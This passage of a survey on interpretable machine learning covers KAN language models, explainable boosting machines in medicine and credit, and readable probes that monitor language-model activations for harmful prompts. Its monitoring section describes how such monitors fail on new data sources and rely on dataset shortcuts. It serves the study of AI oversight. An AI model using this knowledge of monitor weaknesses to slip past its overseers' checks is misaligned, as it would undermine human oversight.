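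The most important test for a reader was whether simple formulas could describe the curves. Alves and Vicente tried to fit the 50 most active curves in each layer, 300 in total, with a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic or one of three standard functions, S-shaped or similar. A curve passed if one of these explained more than 99% of its variation. They then trained new versions of the model with finer splines and repeated the test.

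| Intervals in each spline | Functions mixed in each curve | Validation loss | Most active curves that fit a simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.288 | 97% |
| 5 | 9 | 0.312 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 14 | 0.371 | 13.3% |
| 20 | 24 | 3.02 | 1% |

The version with 20 intervals never trained properly, so its result means little. Alves and Vicente consider the other three losses comparable and attribute the fall from 97% to 13.3% to the curves' greater freedom. Incomplete training may explain part of the fall at ten intervals, where the loss is nearly 30% higher than at two. It is a less convincing explanation at five intervals, where the loss is only 8% higher than at two but most of the fall has already happened.

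In this model, the coarsest splines also gave the lowest loss, so choosing them for readability would not have reduced accuracy compared with finer splines. It is unknown whether this would hold for a larger model or more varied text.

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, training did make the curves simpler, but about 63% of the most active curves in an untrained model also passed. Second, a cubic spline with two intervals is two cubic pieces joined smoothly, and the most common successful formula was a cubic. Replacing the curve with this formula reduces six adjustable numbers to four, which shortens the description slightly but doesn't show what the curve is for. Alves and Vicente say that these fits do not identify laws.

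The results were almost identical for models trained on BabyLM, a collection of about 10 million words that includes speech to children, instead of the fish conversations. In the BabyLM models, 92.8% of the most active curves passed, compared with 64.3% in an untrained model.

Alves and Vicente also used these measurements to rank all the curves by activity and delete the least active. They computed the ranking from the curves alone, without running any text through the model. They could remove 20% to 25% of the curves with almost no effect on the loss, while deleting curves at random did far more damage.

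But an ordinary MLP tolerated similar pruning, so the readable curves gave a small advantage at most. Removing 30% of the KAN's curves raised its loss by 0.008, while removing 30% of the MLP's hidden nodes, even at random, raised its loss by 0.011. At 40%, the increases were about 0.02 for the KAN and 0.03 for the MLP under the best ranking of its nodes.

### Accuracy and speed against ordinary networks

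Alves and Vicente compared the accuracy of four model designs on BabyLM, using about 13.8 million parameters and ten random seeds for each. Two designs had ordinary MLP blocks, one plain and one gated (SwiGLU), and the other two belonged to the KAN family. The main test was BLiMP, which contains pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

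All four designs scored between 62.4% and 63.1%. One of the KAN designs beat the plain MLP by 0.7 points, a statistically reliable difference, but the plain MLP scored highest on a supplementary set of sentence pairs. Every model scored at chance on a test of basic world knowledge. No design was consistently better across these tests.

In both of these KANs, however, a whole group of channels shares one learned curve instead of each connection having its own. Ordinary weight matrices mix the channels, much as in an MLP. The model with 884,736 curves uses a different design, which scored about 59% on a smaller version of BLiMP, while the other four scored about 63%. So the KANs that matched the MLPs in accuracy were not the ones whose curves Alves and Vicente had examined.

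They also ran two larger comparisons. The first used a model of about 125 million parameters, with a tiny neural network on each connection instead of a spline. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 20.96, compared with 16.58 for an MLP of the same size.

The second used models of about 286 million parameters, again with shared curves. The metric was bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The better of two KANs scored 0.8904, and the MLP scored 0.8464. After roughly twice as much training with gentler settings, the KAN improved to 0.8616, still worse than the MLP's earlier result.

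KANs were also slower. At 286 million parameters, the KAN processed about 290,000 tokens a second and the MLP about 508,000. Among the models trained on the fish conversations, the spline KAN took about twice as long as the MLP to train and to generate text. Much of the gap may come from software. One KAN block needed almost the same amount of arithmetic as an MLP block but ran 9.2 times slower on an Apple computer and 5.5 times slower on an Nvidia graphics card. Most of the extra time went on evaluating the curves, for which no optimised code exists yet. Automatically optimising the whole block halved its running time but left it 4.6 times slower than the MLP.

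The larger comparisons are much weaker evidence than the BabyLM results because each rests on single training runs. Alves and Vicente did not train the large MLP for as long as the KAN, and they did not examine individual curves at either of the larger sizes. They say their work does not rule out KANs becoming competitive in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, concluded that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models.

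Earlier comparisons had suggested that KANs' advantages depend on the task. Liu and colleagues' original evidence came mainly from mathematics and physics. On five small formulas, a KAN's error fell roughly with the fourth power of its parameter count, so doubling the count cut the error about 16-fold, while MLPs improved slowly and then stopped, as Wang also reports. Later in 2024, Runpeng Yu and colleagues compared KANs and MLPs with equal parameter counts and computation. KANs did better at representing formulas, but MLPs generally did better on images, sound, text and tables. An MLP with spline curves in place of its fixed nonlinear function matched or beat the KANs on formulas too.

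The best-known success on images is the Kolmogorov-Arnold Transformer, also from 2024. According to Alves and Vicente, it achieved strong results on ImageNet with as many parameters and as much computation as its competitors. But it too shares each curve across a group of channels, and the KANs that fell behind at 286 million parameters were based on it. Its success shows that learned curves can work well in a large image network, but not that anyone can read the network.

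### What a reader gains from 884,736 curves

Unlike an MLP block, a single KAN layer computes each output as a plain sum of 384 curves, one per input, so the inputs do not interact within the layer. An auditor can see from a single curve exactly how raising one activation would change one output, whatever the other 383 activations are. The auditor can also find the highest value an output could reach while the activations stay within given ranges, by adding up the highest points of the 384 curves over those ranges. For an MLP block, finding that maximum can be NP-hard.

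These advantages disappear once the layers are stacked. A layer's outputs depend on the same inputs, so they may not all be able to reach their highest values together, and adding up the highest points of the next layer's curves gives only a rough upper limit on its output. Kolmogorov's theorem shows that two layers of one-input curves can represent any continuous function, so an auditor who knows only that a model consists of such curves knows almost nothing about how complicated its behaviour is. Faroughi and colleagues say that a deep KAN, written out in full, can be as opaque as a standard MLP.

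The number of curves is also an obstacle. Looking at all 884,736 for ten seconds each would take about 2,460 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Pruning a quarter of them would still leave more than 660,000. Converting them to formulas with the method of Sovrano and colleagues would also be impractical. At 2,500 training steps per curve, it would take about 2.2 billion steps, whereas training the language model took 8,000.

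An auditor who did finish would still not know what the curves describe, because their inputs are unlabelled activations. In the concrete model, by contrast, the first layer of curves takes quantities such as age and water content as inputs, so an engineer can compare the curves' shapes with what is known about concrete. The language model's curves also contain only about 5.3 million of its 9.8 million parameters. Most of the rest are in the attention layers, which move information between words and which the KAN design leaves unchanged.

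A program could still use the curves, for instance to compare two versions of a model curve by curve or to list the activations that have the steepest effect on a particular output. Alves and Vicente tested whether the curves are measurable and often simple, but they did not ask anyone to predict the model's answers from its curves or to find a fault planted in them. They note that any claim about what groups of curves do together would need separate experiments that change the curves and observe the effect. Bagrow and Bongard, whose networks are thousands of times smaller, also leave open the question of when interpretable components produce an interpretable model.

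## Auditing decisions made from named variables

The curves in the small language model were hard to use because nobody knew what their inputs stood for. That problem hardly arises when a hospital predicts a patient's risk, a bank scores a loan application or a court estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The inputs are usually columns in a table, such as age, income or previous convictions, and often number fewer than a hundred. Readable models should therefore have their best chance of replacing opaque ones in these settings.

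### How an explainable boosting machine grows

The standard readable model for such tables is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It belongs to the family of additive models, which give each variable its own curve and add up the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve over one variable, and each fⱼₖ is a surface over a selected pair of variables. If the outcome is an amount, such as a price, g leaves E[y] unchanged. If the outcome is yes or no, g turns the probability p of a yes into the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so adding 0.7 to the total roughly doubles the odds.

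*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the main cycle, which forms the first three steps below:

1. Fit a very small decision tree using only the first variable. The tree divides that variable into a few ranges and proposes a correction for each.
2. Add a small fraction of the correction to the variable's curve.
3. Do the same for the next variable, using the error that remains. After the last variable, return to the first and repeat.
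4. Stop when error on held-out data stops falling.
5. Rank all pairs of variables by how much they would reduce the remaining error, and grow a surface for each of the best few.

If the model underestimates hospital stays by 0.4 days for patients over 65, and each tree corrects a fraction 0.01 of the error, one tree raises the age curve by 0.004 days above 65. These steps are so small that the order of the variables does not matter, according to *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced the EBM. The FAST method ranks pairs of variables by cutting each variable in a pair once and checking how much the averages of the four resulting regions would reduce the error.

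An EBM is constructive in most respects. The program adds small trees one at a time and uses held-out data to determine how many to add. Only the list of one-variable curves is fixed in advance. Ordinary boosted trees grow in a similar way, but each tree can mix several variables, so nobody can read thousands of them. In an EBM, every tree in the age curve depends on age alone, so a computer can add them into one curve without changing any prediction. The model stays readable because its designer has ruled out most of the ways the trees could interact.

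Neural additive models keep the same sum but compute each curve with a small neural network that takes only one variable as input. The reader gets the same kind of plot. But the designer fixes the networks in advance and gradient descent trains them together, so these models are not constructive.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a less accurate system learned readable rules from the same kind of data, and one of those rules was that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

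Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using a model with this pattern to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that was protecting them. The project's researchers knew several ways to correct a neural network for asthma, but they chose logistic regression instead because they could not tell what else the networks had learned.

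In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables, and grew an additive model from small trees. The model had one curve for each variable and a term for each of 10 pairs of variables, out of 1,035 possible pairs. They chose the number of pairs by cross-validation (repeated tests on held-out data). The table shows the model's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The last column covers a second task, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days.

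| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many trees voting) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model, curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, so the readable model roughly matched them too.

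The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time anyone could see it on a plot. An expert can delete that curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not change the average prediction. The plots also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, suggests that the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern as well. Nobody noticed at the time, because the readable rule-learning system trained alongside the network had revealed the asthma pattern but not this one.

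Other plots exposed oddities in the data. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no recorded rate fell between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever prepared the data had entered every normal rate as zero. The model's curve still extended across the empty range.

Held-out data could not have revealed the asthma problem. The patients with asthma in the test set had received the same intensive care, so a model that treats asthma as protective predicts their outcomes better than the repaired model does. Choosing the model by held-out accuracy would therefore keep the dangerous curve. The data also contain too little information about patients with asthma who went without that care to show how high the corrected curve should be, so doctors have to supply this knowledge. Deleting the curve may not be enough, since related variables such as wheezing could carry part of the same effect.

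Whether the curve is a fault depends on the model's purpose. In a talk, Caruana (2022) described the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under usual care. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose a treatment.

### Rudin's argument and the objections

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin generalized from cases like this in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. She argued that an explanation fitted to an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always agreed with the model, people could use the explanation instead. She also argued that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy when the variables are meaningful, and that analysts who can see a fault in the data can fix it and train a better model. Many models often have nearly equal accuracy, which is known as the Rashomon effect, and at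 least one of them may well be readable. She therefore proposed that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well.

Her main example from criminal justice was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A short list of rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predicted a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. Many people would object to the use of age and sex in these rules, but a defendant's lawyer could see it and challenge it.

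Critics mostly question the claim about accuracy. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) agrees that complicated models are not always more accurate, but accepts that they can be when the true relationship is complicated and there are enough varied data to learn it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* similarly notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many variables jointly. Rearrest is a favourable example for Rudin because no known model predicts it very well, so choosing a simple model sacrifices little accuracy.

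Another objection is that her proposal needs a test for whether a model is readable. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) points out that interpretability is hard to define and even harder to measure. Without a definition, a company could satisfy the rule with an additive model of several thousand terms. The experiments on human readers also suggest that people given a readable model often miss its mistakes unless someone tells them to look.

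Rudin's objection to fitted explanations holds regardless of how accurate readable models are. Her claim about their accuracy has to be checked against benchmarks, which have changed a great deal since 2019.

### Accuracy on current benchmarks

*TabArena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard for models of tabular data. At its launch in June, two deep networks narrowly led LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program. Pretrained models, which train once, typically on huge numbers of artificial tables, have since overtaken them all. To make a prediction, a pretrained model takes in the user's whole training table along with the new case, without changing its weights. Such a model is even harder to audit than an ordinary neural network, because it has no separate weights fitted to the user's task.

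The next table uses results from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), published at the end of October 2026. They cover 51 datasets and 99 entries, with some methods entered several times. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains the two measures. Elo is a rating based on wins, where a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. The other columns show how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, averaged over datasets, so smaller numbers are better.

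| Model | Elo, all 51 datasets | Shortfall, 38 classification datasets | Shortfall, 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| RealMLP (deep network) | 1,476 | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear model | 988 | 32.1% | 38.7% |

All but Kumo-Tabular are blends of several tuned versions. The best single EBM, which would be easier to audit, has an Elo of 1,220.

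By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%, but the margins are smaller than these percentages suggest. The averages imply that LightGBM's error is roughly 3% lower than the EBM's in classification and 7% lower in regression, while Kumo-Tabular's is about a sixth lower in both. For a yes-or-no task on which the EBM has an AUC of 0.90, cutting the error by a sixth would raise the AUC to about 0.917. That gain might matter in a hospital, but giving it up is a modest loss in performance in exchange for being able to find a curve like the one for asthma.

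Cheon and colleagues compare an EBM on its default settings with a tuned LightGBM, task by task. Across 32 yes-or-no tasks, the EBM had an average AUC of 0.895 and LightGBM 0.894. The tasks include credit and medicine, but not criminal justice.

| Task | Records | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk in Germany | 1,000 | 0.792 | 0.788 |
| Approval of credit cards | 690 | 0.940 | 0.944 |
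| Diabetes | 768 | 0.839 | 0.831 |
| Liver disease | 583 | 0.736 | 0.725 |
| Response to a bank's marketing | 45,211 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| Rise or fall in electricity prices | 45,312 | 0.961 | 0.987 |

The amount of data seems to affect which model does better. The EBM had the higher AUC on 10 of the 13 tasks with fewer than 1,100 records, and LightGBM did on six of the seven with more than 10,000. AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Log-loss measures how good its probabilities are, with lower values being better, and on electricity prices the EBM's was 77% higher than LightGBM's.

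The gaps are larger in regression. Across the 35 regression tasks of Cheon and colleagues, the EBM's error was a median of about 7% higher than LightGBM's. It was no more than 5% higher on 16 tasks, including medical insurance and wages, but more than three times as high on three: checking auction results, predicting computer game frame rates and predicting how long a computer takes to convert a video. In these tasks several inputs act jointly, and an EBM can combine only two at a time. On artificial data whose outcome was the product of three inputs, the EBM did no better than predicting the average every time.

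Those tasks also show how much a reader can miss by studying only the curves and surfaces of Cheon and colleagues' boosted model and ignoring the remainder. Leaving out the remainder raised the model's error by a median of only 4.1%, but it made the error for frame rates about 21 times as high, so an auditor needs the figure for the model being audited rather than the median.

Symbolic regression does well among readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 of them for regression. The EBM ranked first in regression, but its accuracy was not significantly different from PySR's. PySR did especially well with few records and fell behind as datasets grew, apparently because its bias toward short formulas kept it from adding useful detail. In classification, the EBM had a slight lead and most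 of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The comparison included no opaque models, so it does not show how far symbolic regression trails the leaders on TabArena.

An opaque model can also help build a readable one, which an auditor can read without trusting the opaque model. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a pretrained model to choose which variables an EBM should combine. On small regression datasets, an EBM with four such combinations had an average rank of about 2.3 among six models, ahead of the boosted-tree program XGBoost (3.3) but behind the pretrained model (1.6).

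### When variables overlap

A curve is easy to misread if its variable is closely related to another. When x₁ and x₂ are always equal, any function h can move from one curve to the other without changing a single prediction:

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + h(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − h(x₂)]

Near-copies of a variable cause almost as much trouble. Suppose two risk factors each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. One model predicts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and another predicts 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. Their predictions differ by x₁ − x₂, which has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Yet both factors raise the predicted risk in the first model, while x₂ appears protective in the second.

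EBMs tend towards the first kind of model, because fitting the variables in turn, in small steps, shares an effect among related variables. This makes the plots more stable, but it can make a strong effect look like several weak ones. In Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmissions, the four largest contributions to one patient's score came from the number of inpatient visits ever (0.31), in the last 12 months (0.30), in the last six (0.28) and in the last three (0.21). Each one alone raises the odds of readmission by between 24% and 37%, but together they triple the odds. An auditor who wants to know how much frequent hospital stays matter has to recognise that all four variables measure much the same thing.

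Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable and retraining would change the curves of related variables, but they do not measure by how much. Jia and colleagues tested how the choice of pairs changes with less data. They had FAST choose eight pairs using 500 records, then repeated the choice with fewer. Only 60% of the pairs were the same with 400 records, and 58% with 100. Some of this overlap may be due to chance, because the datasets had fewer than ten variables. With six variables there are only 15 possible pairs, so two random choices of eight would share 53% on average. Using the pretrained model to choose gave more overlap, between 60% and 88%. The exact choice mattered less for accuracy as the number of pairs grew, so a pair's presence in an EBM is weak evidence that the two variables interact.

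### More plots than anyone will inspect

The pneumonia model has 56 plots, which a doctor could study in an afternoon. The readmission model has 3,956 variables and 4,456 terms. At one minute per plot, reading it would take 74 hours, or about nine working days, with no time to compare related curves. Its variables also form 7.8 million possible pairs, so the model can include only a tiny fraction of them.

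Caruana and colleagues looked at the six largest contributions for each of three patients rather than trying to examine the whole readmission model. They estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. This is a good way to explain a decision to a patient or a doctor, but a poor way to find another faulty curve like the one for asthma, because someone has to pick a patient whom the curve affects and then notice that it is wrong.

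One suggestion is to sort the terms by importance, since a few terms usually contribute most to the predictions. The best order depends on what the auditor is looking for. A curve for a disease that affects one patient in 10,000 will hardly change the model's AUC, so sorting by AUC would put it near the bottom even if it caused every one of those patients to be sent home. Sorting by the largest contribution a term can make to any patient's score would rank it much higher.

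## Monitoring language models with readable classifiers

A monitor for a language model takes in the model's activations and raises an alarm if they look like those of a harmful request. Of all the uses for readable models, this is the closest to AI oversight. The monitor can be tiny even when the language model is enormous, but its inputs are thousands of unlabeled numbers. By contrast, a hospital's model can have thousands of terms, but each one concerns something a doctor can name.

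### From a linear probe to a polynomial

The standard monitor is a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations:

s = w₀ + w · z

Here z is the list of activations at one layer, often averaged over all tokens in the prompt, and w is a list of weights that a researcher fits to labelled examples. The function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability that the prompt is harmful.

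No monitor has a more readable form than a linear one, because activation i contributes exactly wᵢzᵢ to the score. If z is an average over tokens, the score is the average of the per-token scores, so a reader can see which words raised it, although each token's activations also reflect the words before it.

But a weighted sum cannot represent a warning sign that consists of two activations being high together. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, therefore add products of activations. Their truncated polynomial classifier computes

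s = w₀ + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 up to the chosen degree and r from 1 to 64. The first two terms are the linear probe. The rest use the factored coefficients of Dubey and colleagues, with 64 factors for each degree. For Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 5,376 activations per layer, the degree-5 version has about 1.4 million parameters. A separate coefficient for every monomial would require nearly 4 × 10¹⁶.

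Training adds one degree at a time:

1. Fit the linear probe.
2. Freeze it, and use gradient descent to fit the degree-2 factors so that the total score predicts the labels better.
3. Freeze those factors too, and do the same for degrees 3, 4 and 5.

Oldfield and colleagues took this idea from the layer-by-layer training of Belilovsky and colleagues. The procedure is constructive because it grows the model in steps, but the researchers used held-out data only to choose settings such as the learning rate, not to decide whether to keep each new degree. Freezing should do less harm here than in a layered network, because the terms are added together and a later term can directly offset an earlier one's error. It also means that a reader who has studied the linear part doesn't have to study it again when the model grows. When the researchers trained all five degrees together, the lower-degree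 versions did not work reliably by themselves.

Because every degree gives a usable classifier, the monitor can stop early. It computes the linear score first and continues to the next degree only if σ(s) lies between τ and 1 − τ, where τ is a user-set threshold. With τ = 0.2, the monitor stops after the linear probe if the probe rates a prompt 5% or 95% likely to be harmful, but goes on to degree 2 if the rating is 60%. In tests on Gemma, this method often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. Most classifications therefore have a simple explanation, but the uncertain ones, which an auditor would most want to examine, have the most complicated explanations.

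### Small differences on harmful prompts

The main experiment used WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, each labelled harmful or harmless. Many of the prompts are deliberately deceptive. The researchers built monitors for four language models with up to 30 billion parameters and averaged the results over five random seeds.

They measured performance by F1, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful prompts that set off an alarm:

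F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. If one prompt in ten is harmful, a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, so its F1 is 18%. The table shows F1 on the test prompts, in per cent. The bilinear probe uses only products of two activations, and the MLP has about as many parameters as the polynomial.

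| Monitored model | Linear probe | Bilinear probe | MLP | Degree-5 polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the MLP on all four models, but by less than one point each time. If about half of the test prompts are harmful, its lead of 0.37 points on Gemma amounts to about six prompts out of 1,700. On Llama, the simpler bilinear probe did best. Choosing a polynomial over an opaque MLP therefore appears to lose no accuracy here, but the polynomial is not much better than a linear probe. Its advantage over the linear probe was larger for some kinds of harm. On Gemma, it was almost ten percentage points more accurate on each of two kinds of prompts, those about people's private information and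 those about social stereotypes.

The same experiment shows that choosing a classifier by its score on held-out prompts can mislead. F1 was between 95 and 98 on validation prompts, which came from the same source as the training prompts, but between 83 and 89 on the test prompts. For Qwen, the polynomial led the linear probe by 1.85 points on the validation prompts and by 0.04 on the test prompts. For Llama, anyone choosing by validation score would have picked the polynomial over the bilinear probe, which did better on the test prompts.

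The polynomial was also tested on other datasets, including ToxicChat, which consists of real user prompts, about 7% of them toxic. It caught 82% of the toxic prompts, but more than half of its alarms were false according to the dataset's labels. Its F1 was 57.7, compared with 46.3 for the linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues mainly attribute the false alarms to differing standards of harm. For example, their monitor flagged a request for a love story in which the girl dies, which ToxicChat counts as harmless. They found this by reading the prompts, since the monitor's coefficients don't show where it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

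Monitors of this size are useful even if nobody can read them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's best probe, which learns how much attention to give each token, outperformed language models used as monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to a language model reduced the error further, though the error bars were wide. This avoids running the language model on easy prompts, but it leaves the hard ones to another model that nobody can read.

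### Exact explanations that nobody understands

The polynomial's main advantage over an MLP is that a reader can calculate how much any pair of activations contributed to the score:

cᵢⱼ = 2zᵢzⱼ Σᵣ λᵣuᵣᵢuᵣⱼ

The sum uses the 64 factors of degree 2. Oldfield and colleagues tried this on a prompt asking for instructions to make a nuclear bomb. The degree-2 version of the Gemma monitor gave the prompt a score of 18.11, which indicates that it is almost certainly harmful. Among the pairs that raised the score most, activations 4830 and 2483 and activations 4830 and 4916 each added about 0.005. The pair of activations 4830 and 1960 lowered the score by 0.002.

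These numbers are exact, but each of the leading pairs supplied only about 1/3,600 of the score. The layer has more than 14 million pairs, and removing the top hundred would not change the monitor's verdict. Although the monitor's form is readable, a reader has no idea what activation 4830 represents, and the researchers concede that such combinations "lack obvious legibility to humans".

Understanding the monitor would not mean understanding the language model. Changing one of the monitor's coefficients changes when it raises an alarm, but not what the language model writes. Fomin (2026) makes a similar distinction in *When Benchmarks Lie*, a study of monitors for malicious prompts. Reading such a monitor shows which patterns it detects, but not whether the language model would comply with the request or refuse it.

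A readable monitor can help people find faults in the monitor itself, such as an alarm that responds to the formatting of a prompt instead of its content. People can find these faults only if the monitor's inputs have names.

### Replacing activations with named features

Names can come from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Pearce and colleagues used to turn activations into features. Another language model usually describes each feature after reading text that activates it. Oldfield and colleagues suggest building polynomials from such features, but most existing evidence comes from linear probes.

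Tillman and Mossing (2025) report some encouraging results in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They trained an autoencoder with about half a million features on GPT-4o and recorded each feature's highest value in a passage. They then fitted probes to the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes each probe had to distinguish. On familiar data, these probes generally beat probes on raw activations. With enough training examples, ten features were nearly sufficient to detect harassment. A person could read a weighted sum of ten described features in a minute.

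On unfamiliar data, such as passages in other languages, the feature probes did worse than raw probes in two of four comparisons, even when the two did equally well on familiar data. Tillman and Mossing succeeded more consistently by adding a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and probing the activations that follow. But this method requires extra computation and leaves the probe's inputs unnamed.

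Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, with 113 classification tasks, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They simulated a researcher who chooses the best of several ordinary methods on validation data, then added a probe on autoencoder features to the options. The simulated researcher chose the new probe for 14 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The extra option also did not help on average when training data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. Taking each feature's highest value across the text, as Tillman and Mossing did, raised the share of tasks on which the feature probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

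The failures show that a feature's description can be misleading. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase almost perfectly in English text, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64 because it does not respond to the French phrase. Another feature identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who trusted these descriptions would expect the first feature to work in French and would not expect the second to detect Italian places.

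Features can still help people find faults in data. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature that distinguished AI-written text from human text responded mainly to punctuation. They then found that the AI texts in the dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They could reach the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at where it responded most, but the features made the fault easier to find, mainly because tools for describing features already existed.

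Better autoencoders might close some of the gap in accuracy. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested detection on artificial data with known features. Ordinary probes reached an F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder, which suggests that the gap comes partly from weaknesses in current autoencoders and not just from noisy data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that linear probes on raw activations were better at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Partly for this reason, they made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

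Autoencoder features seem more useful when there are no harmful examples to train on. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes monitors that learn only from safe data and flag whatever looks unusual. For one of these monitors, switching from raw activations to autoencoder features raised the average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters.

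Accuracy is also weak evidence that a classifier's features are named correctly. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes features that appeared to separate good reasoning from bad, but most of the separation depended on whether the solution was complete. An ordinary text classifier did as well as the features. *Clarity* (2026), which studies models that predict through named concepts, finds that models with almost identical accuracy can differ drastically in interpretability.

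### Prompts from new sources

Fomin tested how much monitors depend on where their training prompts come from. He combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, and repeatedly trained a monitor on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but only 0.912 on new datasets. Most of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a monitor can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

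On new datasets, a probe on Llama's autoencoder features had an AUC of 0.838 and an MLP had 0.841, both well below the linear probe. For Gemma-3-27B, however, the feature probe did better than the probe on raw activations, classifying 76.2% of prompts correctly compared with 68.3%. The best inputs may therefore depend on the language model or its autoencoder.

The named features made it possible to look for shortcuts. For each feature j, Fomin calculated

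rⱼ = smallest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets)

taking each dataset out in turn. A feature with rⱼ near 1 matters whichever datasets are present. A feature with rⱼ below 0.5 loses at least half of its weight when a particular dataset is missing, so it probably helps the monitor to recognise that dataset. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama were shortcuts, and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The count is sensitive to the cut-off. On Llama, it ranges from 14% to 56% of the features for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7.

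This resembles the precaution of growing a GMDH network on many splits of the data and counting which units survive. But finding the shortcuts did not improve the monitor. Removing all 14 from the Llama monitor changed its AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried the same information. An overseer may therefore be unable to repair a monitor by deleting its bad rules, since thousands of other features may substitute for them.

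Fomin also multiplied each feature's contribution by rⱼ to make shortcuts less prominent in explanations of individual alarms. This changed the 20 most important features for 98% of prompts, but nobody has yet tested whether people find the new explanations more helpful.

### Detecting lies

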